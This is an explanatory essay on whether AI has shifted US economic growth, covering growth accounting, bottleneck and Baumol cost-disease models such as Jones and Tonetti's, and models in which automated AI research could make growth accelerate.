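# Has AI changed the course of economic growth? What growth rates and bottleneck analysis can show

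## What a transformative economic inflection would be

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, which supplies most of the data on the subject, growth has been fairly steady since the late nineteenth century. An inflection is a lasting change in the growth rate. In 2026, several company leaders and at least one prominent researcher argued that artificial intelligence had already caused one. Economists can assess this claim by measuring whether growth rates have changed and by looking for bottlenecks, meaning inputs or tasks whose scarcity would limit total output however abundant AI made everything else.

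The boldest version of the claim comes from Stripe, which processes payments for more than five million businesses. In August 2026 its leaders told investors that January 1 had marked the "beginning of the singularity", as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The word usually means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself, but Stripe's leaders meant something narrower, a large inflection in long-run trends. Their example, in a passage that appears in the critical essay *The silicon god delusion*, was a huge increase in the founding of new firms. Patrick Collison, one of Stripe's two chief executives, had shown the chart behind this in April, with the monthly count of new businesses on Stripe rising steeply since the start of the year. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* he called the talk of a singularity "a bit tongue in cheek", then added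 "but only a bit". Stripe (2026) also told investors in its letter that it saw no ceiling on the size of the world economy, now somewhat above $100 trillion, and that it was worth thinking about a "quadrillion-dollar world" and listing the bottlenecks on the way to it.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a more conventional version, the argument that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were moving into the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, a new technology requires effort from firms at first and benefits them later.

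The claim that AI has put the economy on a new path combines four claims: that growth has departed from its trend, that the change will last, that AI caused it, and that it is large enough to be called transformative. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and each needs different evidence.

Noisy statistics make it hard to tell whether growth has left its trend. Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, reported that output per hour grew at an annualised 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but only 2.1 percent over the full year. It is harder still to tell whether a change will last, because the figures that would settle it do not exist yet, so any judgment has to rest on why growth rose. AI may not be the cause, since growth and AI use can rise together for unrelated reasons. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial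 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI. Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, attributes it to heavier use of existing capital, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026). Even two people who agree on every number can disagree about whether the change is large enough to be transformative, if one has growth of 5 percent in mind and the other 30 percent.

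Collison's chart is relevant to the departure from trend but to little else. It also counts firms on one company's platform, which is quite different from measuring what the economy produces.

### Output per hour and what lies behind it

An economy can produce more simply because people work more hours, so economists start with labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to see what technology contributes. Labour productivity can itself rise for different reasons.

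A bakery uses 100 hours of work a week to make 1,000 loaves, or 10 loaves an hour. The staff receive 60 percent of its income and the owners of the ovens and the building receive 40 percent, which is about the split in the US economy. Suppose the owner buys 10 percent more equipment and changes nothing else. In standard growth accounting, extra capital raises output in proportion to capital's share of income, so the bakery's output rises by about 0.4 × 10 = 4 percent, to 1,040 loaves. Suppose instead that a better baking schedule lets the same staff make 1,040 loaves with the same ovens. In both cases, labour productivity rises to 10.4 loaves an hour.

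Buying the ovens is capital deepening: growth in the capital available per hour of work. The better schedule is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital together. The sum that separates them is:

growth in TFP = growth in output per hour − (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

This gives 4 − 0.4 × 10 = 0 percent with the new ovens and 4 − 0 = 4 percent with the new schedule.

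This distinction matters for AI because spending on data centres can raise output per hour through capital deepening alone, without any improvement in how work is done. That gain is real, but someone has to pay for the equipment, and each additional piece adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same.

TFP has a weakness too, because economists calculate it as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain. If the bakery's ovens had stood half empty in a slow year and customers then came back, the same staff might again go from 1,000 loaves to 1,040, and measured TFP would rise 4 percent even though they had learned nothing new. Economists try to remove such swings by estimating how hard firms are working their existing staff and machines. The result, utilisation-adjusted TFP, is the closest of the three measures to what people usually mean when they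 say a technology has made an economy more productive.

### A higher level or a faster rate

A level effect is a one-off gain in output that raises measured growth only while the gain is arriving. Suppose AI lets every firm produce 10 percent more from the same inputs, and that this improvement takes five years to spread and leads to no further gains. An economy that used to grow at 2 percent a year will grow at about 4 percent for those five years and then go back to 2. Its output will stay 10 percent above the old path, which is a considerable benefit. If growth had instead stayed at the higher rate, output after thirty years would be 77 percent above the old path.

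These two economies have the same growth figures for the first five years, so an analyst who had only the growth rate could not tell them apart in that period, however good the data.

AI may not escape this problem by speeding up research, even though new ideas sustain growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a standard growth model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. In that model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the eventual stock of ideas but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster. The researchers add that their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so its estimate of AI's effect through innovation is probably too low.

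Small differences in a lasting growth rate compound into large differences in size:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 times | 116 years |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.6 times | 78 years |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 24 years |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 51 times | 8.8 years |

Raising the growth rate from 2 to 3 percent cuts the doubling time by a third. The last column also shows that a world economy growing at 3 percent would reach a quadrillion dollars in under eighty years without any inflection, so predicting an economy of that size is radical only if the predicted date is early.

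The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and then calculating the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another fifteen years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Growth would also have to climb from its present rate, and any slow years at the start would have to be offset by even faster growth later.

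### The 2 percent baseline

The usual benchmark is the long-run US growth rate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Total output grows faster than that when the population is rising. Electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived during that period, but none of them changed the per-person growth rate for long.

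One reading of this record is that AI will not change the growth rate either. In lecture slides of the same title, Jones (2026) raises another possibility, that the great inventions kept growth from slowing down. AI might then be the latest of these inventions and keep growth at 2 percent for a few more decades. This complicates any test that relies on trends, because AI could be contributing a great deal to growth while the growth rate stays the same. An inflection is a departure from past growth, but the effect of AI is the difference from what would have happened without it, which nobody observes.

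The choice of baseline can even reverse the conclusion. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* compares Stripe's letter with projections from the Congressional Budget Office, the US legislature's forecasting agency, which put total GDP growth below 2 percent throughout the forecast period. Steady growth of 2 percent per person would exceed that forecast, and someone might well credit AI with it, even though it would be ordinary by the standard of the past 150 years.

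Economists treat the steady growth of industrial economies as one of the "Kaldor facts", regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957 and around which much of growth theory was built. But Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that steady growth is the anomaly over a longer span. The Industrial Revolution accelerated the world economy, and they see no reason to insist that this cannot happen again. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu makes a similar case, citing the shift to farming and the many times that countries catching up with richer ones have had double-digit growth. Catching up is easier, though, because a poor country can adopt machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. No rich economy has sustained growth of 10 percent a year through its own inventions.

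### How large is transformative?

Authors who write about AI and growth use thresholds that differ by a factor of ten or more.

The low end of the range is a boom like the one the internet brought in the 1990s. This is roughly the "modest" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and leaves GDP 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. Anthropic's plain-language version, *What will our economic future look like?*, acknowledges that such an effect is hard to see in national statistics. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects even less, about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years, according to Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025).

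In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, the normal growth rate doubles and GDP is 8.3 percent higher by 2030. That would be a bigger change than the internet or the railways. Many mainstream forecasts are close to this. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a prediction from Goldman Sachs that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year and another, by three academic economists, of 2.8 points. Moll and Imas regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years and call it "already massive". It would certainly be an inflection if it lasted, but most people who use the word "transformative" mean something larger.

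Forecasters disagree more sharply about double-digit growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. The "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15 percent by 2030, enough to double the economy about every five years. Moll and Imas think rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely within the ten to fifteen years they consider, and they have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

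The most demanding threshold in common use is 30 percent annual growth. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, cite it as one proposed marker and put it at about ten times the average of the industrial age. That implies an average near 3 percent, which includes population growth because the measure is total output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses growth above 30 percent as the strict bar for "explosive growth". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) have a similar threshold in mind when they ask whether AI could speed up growth by an order of magnitude, as the Industrial Revolution did. In growth theory, however, explosive growth more often means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it would if the number of robots doubled in one year and tripled in the next. By that definition, steady 30 percent growth is not explosive, while an economy growing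 at 5 percent could be on an explosive path if its growth rate kept rising.

Some definitions don't use a number. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 formulation, which many later authors adopted, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Trammell and Korinek define it by its mechanism, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. These definitions capture the idea better than a numerical cut-off does, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a sharp boundary, but a cut-off is easier to test. Growth of 30 percent would soon be clear in quarterly statistics, while noise in the data could obscure an effect the size of the internet's for years.

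A low reading today does not rule out a transformative inflection later. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027, and they point out that the muted effects so far in the US labour market are equally consistent with a modest future and the early years of an extreme one.

The impressive abilities of AI systems do not settle the question either. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and still expect single-digit growth. Korinek told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), that AI which can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Even wide use may not be enough where production also depends on tasks that AI cannot do. Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million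 times as productive.

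## Models in which hard-to-automate tasks hold growth back

Computing power has grown much faster than output because producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and computers help with only some of them. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. When every task is essential to production, the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links, limit total output.

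Michael Kremer built a model on this idea in 1993 and named it the O-ring model, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The launch would have ended in disaster even if every other part had been perfect. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, bottlenecks can hold growth down however good the machines become, but growth can also explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. The later debate is largely about how close the economy will get to automating all of that work, how long that will take, and what growth will look like in the meantime.

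### How a scarce task limits output

Suppose a bakery needs two kinds of work, baking bread and serving customers, and each accounts for half of its costs. If the owner installs ovens that bake twice as much, sales will not double, because the same people are still serving. Sales may rise somewhat, since well-stocked shelves save the servers some time. How much they rise depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

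Let B be the amount of baking, C the amount of serving and Y the bakery's output, and count each of them as 1 at the start. The standard formula is then:

1/Y^r = ½ × 1/B^r + ½ × 1/C^r, where r = (1 − σ)/σ

If σ is below one, r is positive. As baking increases, the baking term shrinks towards zero but the serving term stays the same, so output cannot exceed a ceiling that depends on the amount of serving. When σ is 0.5, r is 1, and output rises by 33 percent with twice as much baking, 82 percent with ten times as much, and 100 percent with an unlimited amount. When σ is 0.3, unlimited baking raises output by only 35 percent. If σ is one or more, unlimited baking would mean unlimited output.

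### What unlimited productivity would add

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this kind of formula to ask how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. The answer depends only on σ and s, the share of total costs that those tasks account for.

The bakery shows why. Multiplying both sides of its formula by Y^r gives:

1 = ½ × (Y/B)^r + ½ × (Y/C)^r

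In competitive markets, the two terms on the right are the shares of cost that go to baking and to serving. If baking's share is s, serving's share is 1 − s. Now let baking become unlimited. The baking term falls to zero, so the serving term must grow from 1 − s to 1, which is an increase by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The amount of serving has not changed, so the whole increase must come from Y^r. Output itself therefore grows by a factor of:

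(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The same formula holds for any set of tasks in an economy of any size. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take the two-thirds of GDP that goes to labour and suppose that machines become infinitely productive at half of that labour, so s is one-third.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2 percent) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Added to yearly growth if the cognitive gain takes ten years |
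|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent | 1.75 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 percent | 50 percent | 4.1 points |
| 0.75 | 6.2 percent | 238 percent | 12.9 points |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They give the gain from cognitive work at that value as a factor of 1.18, but direct calculation gives 1.19.

A gain of 19 percent spread evenly over ten years adds about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth, nearly enough to double a growth rate of 2 percent. In the eleventh year those tasks add nothing more, and growth falls back to its earlier rate. A decade of faster growth can therefore be a level effect. At a σ of 0.75, the same one-off change would bring ten years of double-digit growth, which most people would call transformative at the time, but the faster growth would still be temporary.

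The formula leaves out part of the potential gain from AI, because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of all other work fixed, as if the people who used to do the cognitive tasks stopped working. If those people instead moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the labour available for those tasks would double. With capital unchanged and a σ of 0.3, the gain would then be about 48 percent. Few accountants would be as good at electrical work as electricians, at least at first, so the likely result is a one-time gain of between 19 and 48 percent.

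### Baumol's cost disease

Machines usually improve gradually, and weak links then affect growth through wages and prices. The economist William Baumol described the process in the 1960s. Suppose that factories become more productive every year and nursing does not. Factory wages rise, and hospitals have to raise wages too or lose their staff. Nursing becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and because people cannot easily replace it with more goods, it takes up a growing share of spending. The economy's growth rate is an average over all its activities, weighted by their shares of cost. As the slow activities gain weight, the average falls towards their rate, although the economy keeps getting richer. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

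The slowdown can be large even if the fast-growing activities keep growing at the same rate. Suppose two kinds of work start with equal shares of cost and have a σ of 0.5, and the amount of one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 0.5 percent. Total output at first grows by about 5.3 percent a year. That rate falls to 3.2 percent after ten years, 1.3 percent after twenty-five, and 0.6 percent after fifty.

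Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines can never take over 5 percent of tasks. Their candidates include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. If σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output by 3.6. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 percent a year, which is slower than the economy grows today.

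If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes because they can produce more machines without being limited by human labor. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that need humans keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti have constructed examples of this case with explosive growth and examples without it.

### What automation contributed to past growth

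Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much of past US growth came from automation. The numbers have changed between drafts, and those that follow come from Version 0.4, dated March 2026, unless another source is named. They divide the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

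The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other progress unrelated to automation. In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline contributed at most −0.1 percent a year. It follows that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

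In this account, the gains from automating a task come only after the switch. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs don't change at first. The gains follow because the machine then improves faster than the worker would have. To measure how much this mattered, Jones and Tonetti suppose that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would have disappeared, because machines did only about a third of tasks in 1950, and even spectacular progress on that third would soon have had little effect.

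They repeat the exercise for single industries, freezing automation in 1987 for most of them. This removes 57 percent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, about half in retail and software, and only 20 percent in computers and electronics, where baseline improvement was also large.

This requires knowing what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. They asked it to list, for each sector, a hundred or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals and averaged the answers. By this estimate, machines performed 33 percent of tasks in private business in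 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and in their January draft they described it as the key "weak link" in the results. They also appear to have left a mistake in the printed instructions for the motor vehicle industry, where they still ask ChatGPT to take into account the fraction of farms that have automated each task.

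A more serious problem is that the results depend heavily on the answer. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate and keep everything else the same, the upper limit on baseline improvement in private business rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth. The minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The true gap could still be larger, but the data would no longer show that machines had improved much faster than people. An error of this size is hard to rule out because nobody else has measured the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not reveal a bias that all the answers share.

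The choice of σ has a smaller effect on the historical results. With σ at 0.1, the economy without new automation still loses at least 57 percent of its TFP growth. The main estimate has also varied. The January draft attributed "essentially all" TFP growth since 1950 to continued automation, while *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

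### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for new ideas, which improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop raises growth, while weak links hold it back. Jones and Tonetti run the model from 2020 under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of US private business, and machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth rises from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with steady growth. The figure is 15 percent in Jones's slides from May 2026.

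In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, when their annual rate of improvement was 9.5 percentage points higher than people's. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model would stop being a usable description long before then. Growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in an even faster version in the May slides, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere" after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

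Growth statistics are already enough to distinguish these two simulations. In the fast one, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020 and should reach roughly 5 percent by 2026. Recent US growth has been well below that, so the economy is either not on that path or behind its schedule.

Growth statistics are far less useful within the slow simulation, which Jones and Tonetti run with three different endings. In one, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. In another, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent. In the last, machines take over every task and growth explodes. For the first 75 years, growth rises slowly in all three, and their paths are indistinguishable.

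This happens because a permanent bottleneck looks like any other unautomated task until few other tasks are left to automate. People still do about 19 percent of tasks, by the ChatGPT measure. If machines took over 1.7 percent of those remaining tasks each year, the human share would take more than a century to fall to 3 percent. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the decline takes less time, but machines still have plenty of other tasks to take over for most of a lifetime.

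Even with perfect growth data, an economist in 2090 could therefore not tell whether bottlenecks were permanent or giving way. Either case could produce growth of 2 or 3 percent, or several decades of gentle acceleration. She would have to find out whether machines could do the tasks that people were still doing.

The 75-year figure assumes that only 3 percent of tasks can never be automated. If the true share were 15 percent, the economy would reach that limit in about fourteen years at the current rate of automation, and the Baumol slowdown would begin much earlier. The more such tasks there are, the sooner their effect would appear in growth rates.

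### How weak are the weak links?

The results of these models depend almost entirely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti support their value of 0.3 with studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. They cite a review of these studies that finds a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. When capital gets cheaper, firms can use more of it on tasks that machines already do, and they can also automate more tasks. Substitution between capital and labour should therefore be easier than substitution between tasks, so these estimates are upper limits for σ.

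Their other evidence comes from computers. Computing power has become vastly more abundant, but the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, that share should have grown.

This is good evidence that σ is below one, but much weaker evidence that it is 0.3 rather than 0.6, since computing would lose income share at either value as it became more abundant. The estimates also come from periods in which the price of capital changed by a few percent a year. Nobody has observed what happens to the demand for other work when a third of all tasks become practically free.

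The uncertainty matters because the gains rise steeply with σ. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu consider the Baumol objection to explosive growth relatively weak. They grant that regulation, or a preference for things made by people, might prevent the automation of large parts of the economy, but they still expect massive temporary gains in output. Whether they are right depends on σ, as they acknowledge for many arguments in this debate. Infinite productivity in 95 percent of tasks multiplies output by 3.6 at a σ of 0.3 and by 20 at a σ of 0.5. If the change took twenty years, it would add 6.6 percentage points to annual growth in the first case and 16 in the second. In the second case, growth would stay in double digits for two decades even with permanent weak links.

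The long-run outcome of the slow simulation is sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti use a single index to measure the strength of the loop between output, research and automation, and growth accelerates without limit if the index is above one. The index is 0.95 when σ is 0.3, but their approximate formula gives about 1.3 when σ is 0.5. A fairly small change in σ, which economists know only roughly, would therefore turn a slow climb into an eventual explosion.

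Jones seems to have moved the other way. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones's essay in that journal has an example in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives this result if σ is 0.2. At that value, unlimited productivity in a third of the economy would add only 11 percent to GDP.

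### Will automation go on at its old pace?

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because of a different view of robots. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person, including any tasks needed for growth that Jones and Tonetti consider hard to automate. The blogger argues that the elasticity will no longer matter once human labour is no longer the scarce input.

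Bayesian Investor's forecast is compatible with the logic of weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes when machines take over the last human task, and Bayesian Investor expects that to happen much earlier. The supporting evidence is a steep rise in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Those are mostly computer tasks, however, and Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work without comparable measurements. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. One slow technology does not establish a rule either, but it shows how long the last part of automating a task can take.

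The claim that σ would stop mattering is too strong. Bayesian Investor expects weak links such as energy to remain after 2030. Growth would then depend on how easily the economy could use less energy per unit of output, which is again an elasticity of substitution. Conversable Economist also lists land, natural resources and the slow adjustment of organisations and politics. Robots might ease some of these shortages by building power stations, but they cannot make more land.

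Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that past automation is a good guide. Coey finds nothing specific to AI in Jones and Tonetti's model and thinks a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its building blocks. Their data series end between 2017 and 2023, so they cover very little of the generative AI period. If something fundamental changed in the past few years, a model fitted to earlier decades would not capture it.

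One of Coey's suggestions for improving the model concerns the direction of research. In the simulations, new ideas improve machines at the same rate on every task, whereas real companies have strong reasons to concentrate on bottlenecks, because scarce tasks are expensive. But companies already had this incentive when they achieved the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, and Jones and Tonetti already assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. For AI to raise that rate, it would have to make hard-to-automate tasks easier to automate, since higher rewards alone would not be enough.

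Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a separate input, which firms could increase through investment. In software engineering, AI already resembles such a worker. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, any machine that can do a task on its own already counts as capital, which firms can also accumulate. Even a large number of digital workers would relieve the bottlenecks only if they could do the tasks that are still scarce, and they cannot do tasks such as rewiring a building.

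Another of Coey's points is more damaging to the long-run results. In the model, either a person or a machine performs each task, so AI can never make people better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti defend their low rate of human improvement by arguing that a college graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. The comparison would look different if today's graduate had a computer. They could reply that writing an essay consists of smaller tasks, some of which the computer has taken over. But when a nurse works with an AI adviser, it may be impossible to separate the machine's task from the nurse's. If such help raised people's productivity in the remaining tasks by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5, an economy with permanent weak links would keep growing at about its present rate, and the Baumol slowdown would be much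 weaker.

Coey has not built these alternatives and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". Separating ideas about AI from all other ideas is the proposal that would alter growth most. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which grows as the whole economy invests in research. If AI systems could improve AI directly, that part of the loop could run much faster than the rest of the economy, even while many weak links remained.

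## Models in which growth accelerates despite bottlenecks

Even when AI improves AI, ideas become harder to find, because researchers use up the easy improvements first. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and cannot gain from removing it again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow.

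Automation can offset this because the number of researchers is then no longer fixed. When a company makes its AI software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If those copies can do research, research effort doubles too. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the research effort. In a simple version of the standard model:

growth rate of A = constant × R / A^β

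β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so growth speeds up when β is below one. Economists often express this as the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In this version, it equals 1/β. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and the company never buys another chip.

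| Return to research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With a return of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Growth theorists call this a singularity, though real software would reach some limit first.

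### Loops between sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software, for instance, might help engineers design better chips, and software research would then run faster on those chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research.

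Two sectors are enough to show how the loops offset diminishing returns. Suppose that software becomes 1 percent better and the amount of improvement researchers add each year rises by a percent. If a is below one, yearly improvements do not keep up with the level of the software, and its growth rate falls. Let d be the same figure for chips. Then let b be the percentage by which 1 percent better chips raise the yearly improvement in software, and c the percentage by which 1 percent better software raises the yearly improvement in chips. When a and d are both below one, growth accelerates if:

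b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

The left side measures the feedback between the two sectors, and the right side measures the diminishing returns within them. If a and d are 0.7, growth in either sector alone would slow toward zero. But if b and c are 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.09. Making both technologies 1 percent better then raises yearly improvements by 1.1 percent, so growth accelerates.

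With more sectors, the percentages form a matrix, a square table in which each entry gives the effect of one stock of technology or equipment on the yearly growth of another. Growth accelerates when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above one. The matrix includes the economic loop through stocks funded by output, such as computing power.

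Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. The two-sector condition suggests why so little automation elsewhere might be enough. If a is already close to one for software, the right side is close to zero, so weak feedback from other sectors can satisfy the condition. The result depends on the assumption that software research is fully automated, and the simulation does not predict when AI companies will achieve that.

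### How fast human tasks would have to disappear

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over people's remaining essential tasks quickly enough. They need not assume that bottlenecks are weak or that machines can easily make up for a missing human.

A related model shows why speed matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the logic of weak links to AI research itself. Let L be the number of human researchers, h the share of research tasks that only humans can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed:

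L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

This ceiling rises as long as h keeps falling. If h stops falling, the ceiling stays fixed and human tasks eventually hold research back. Halving h would double the ceiling even if no task could make up for any other, because the same people could concentrate on half as many tasks. It would multiply the ceiling by 5.9 at a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, and by 2.7 at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Research can therefore accelerate without full automation if h falls fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

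By Jones and Tonetti's measure, US firms have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve the human share in 40 years. Tadepalli's figures for AI research imply that better software alone automates about 69 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. This difference in automation rates separates the two groups of models more than σ does. Tadepalli's condition on the falling human share would still hold comfortably if σ were 0.3.

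The 69 percent comes from an indirect calculation that starts with METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of attempts, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli then uses 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the remaining work.

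This step relies on a strong assumption in Tadepalli's model, that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But the weak links that worry Jones and Tonetti can be quite short, such as deciding which matrix to invert. A lab in which AI handled week-long programming projects might still need a person for ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result was worth pursuing. If many research tasks are like that, the human share is falling more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

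### Whether computing power limits AI research

A fully automated research team would still need to test its ideas, and testing AI systems takes a lot of computing power. If AI labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, a company that automates its researchers will soon have more ideas than it has the computing power to test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analysed a loop in which AI fully replaces human researchers but the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ, here the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, is above one, the loop can explode as long as the return to research is high enough. If σ is below one, the loop can explode only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because progress would then have exploded with human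 researchers alone.

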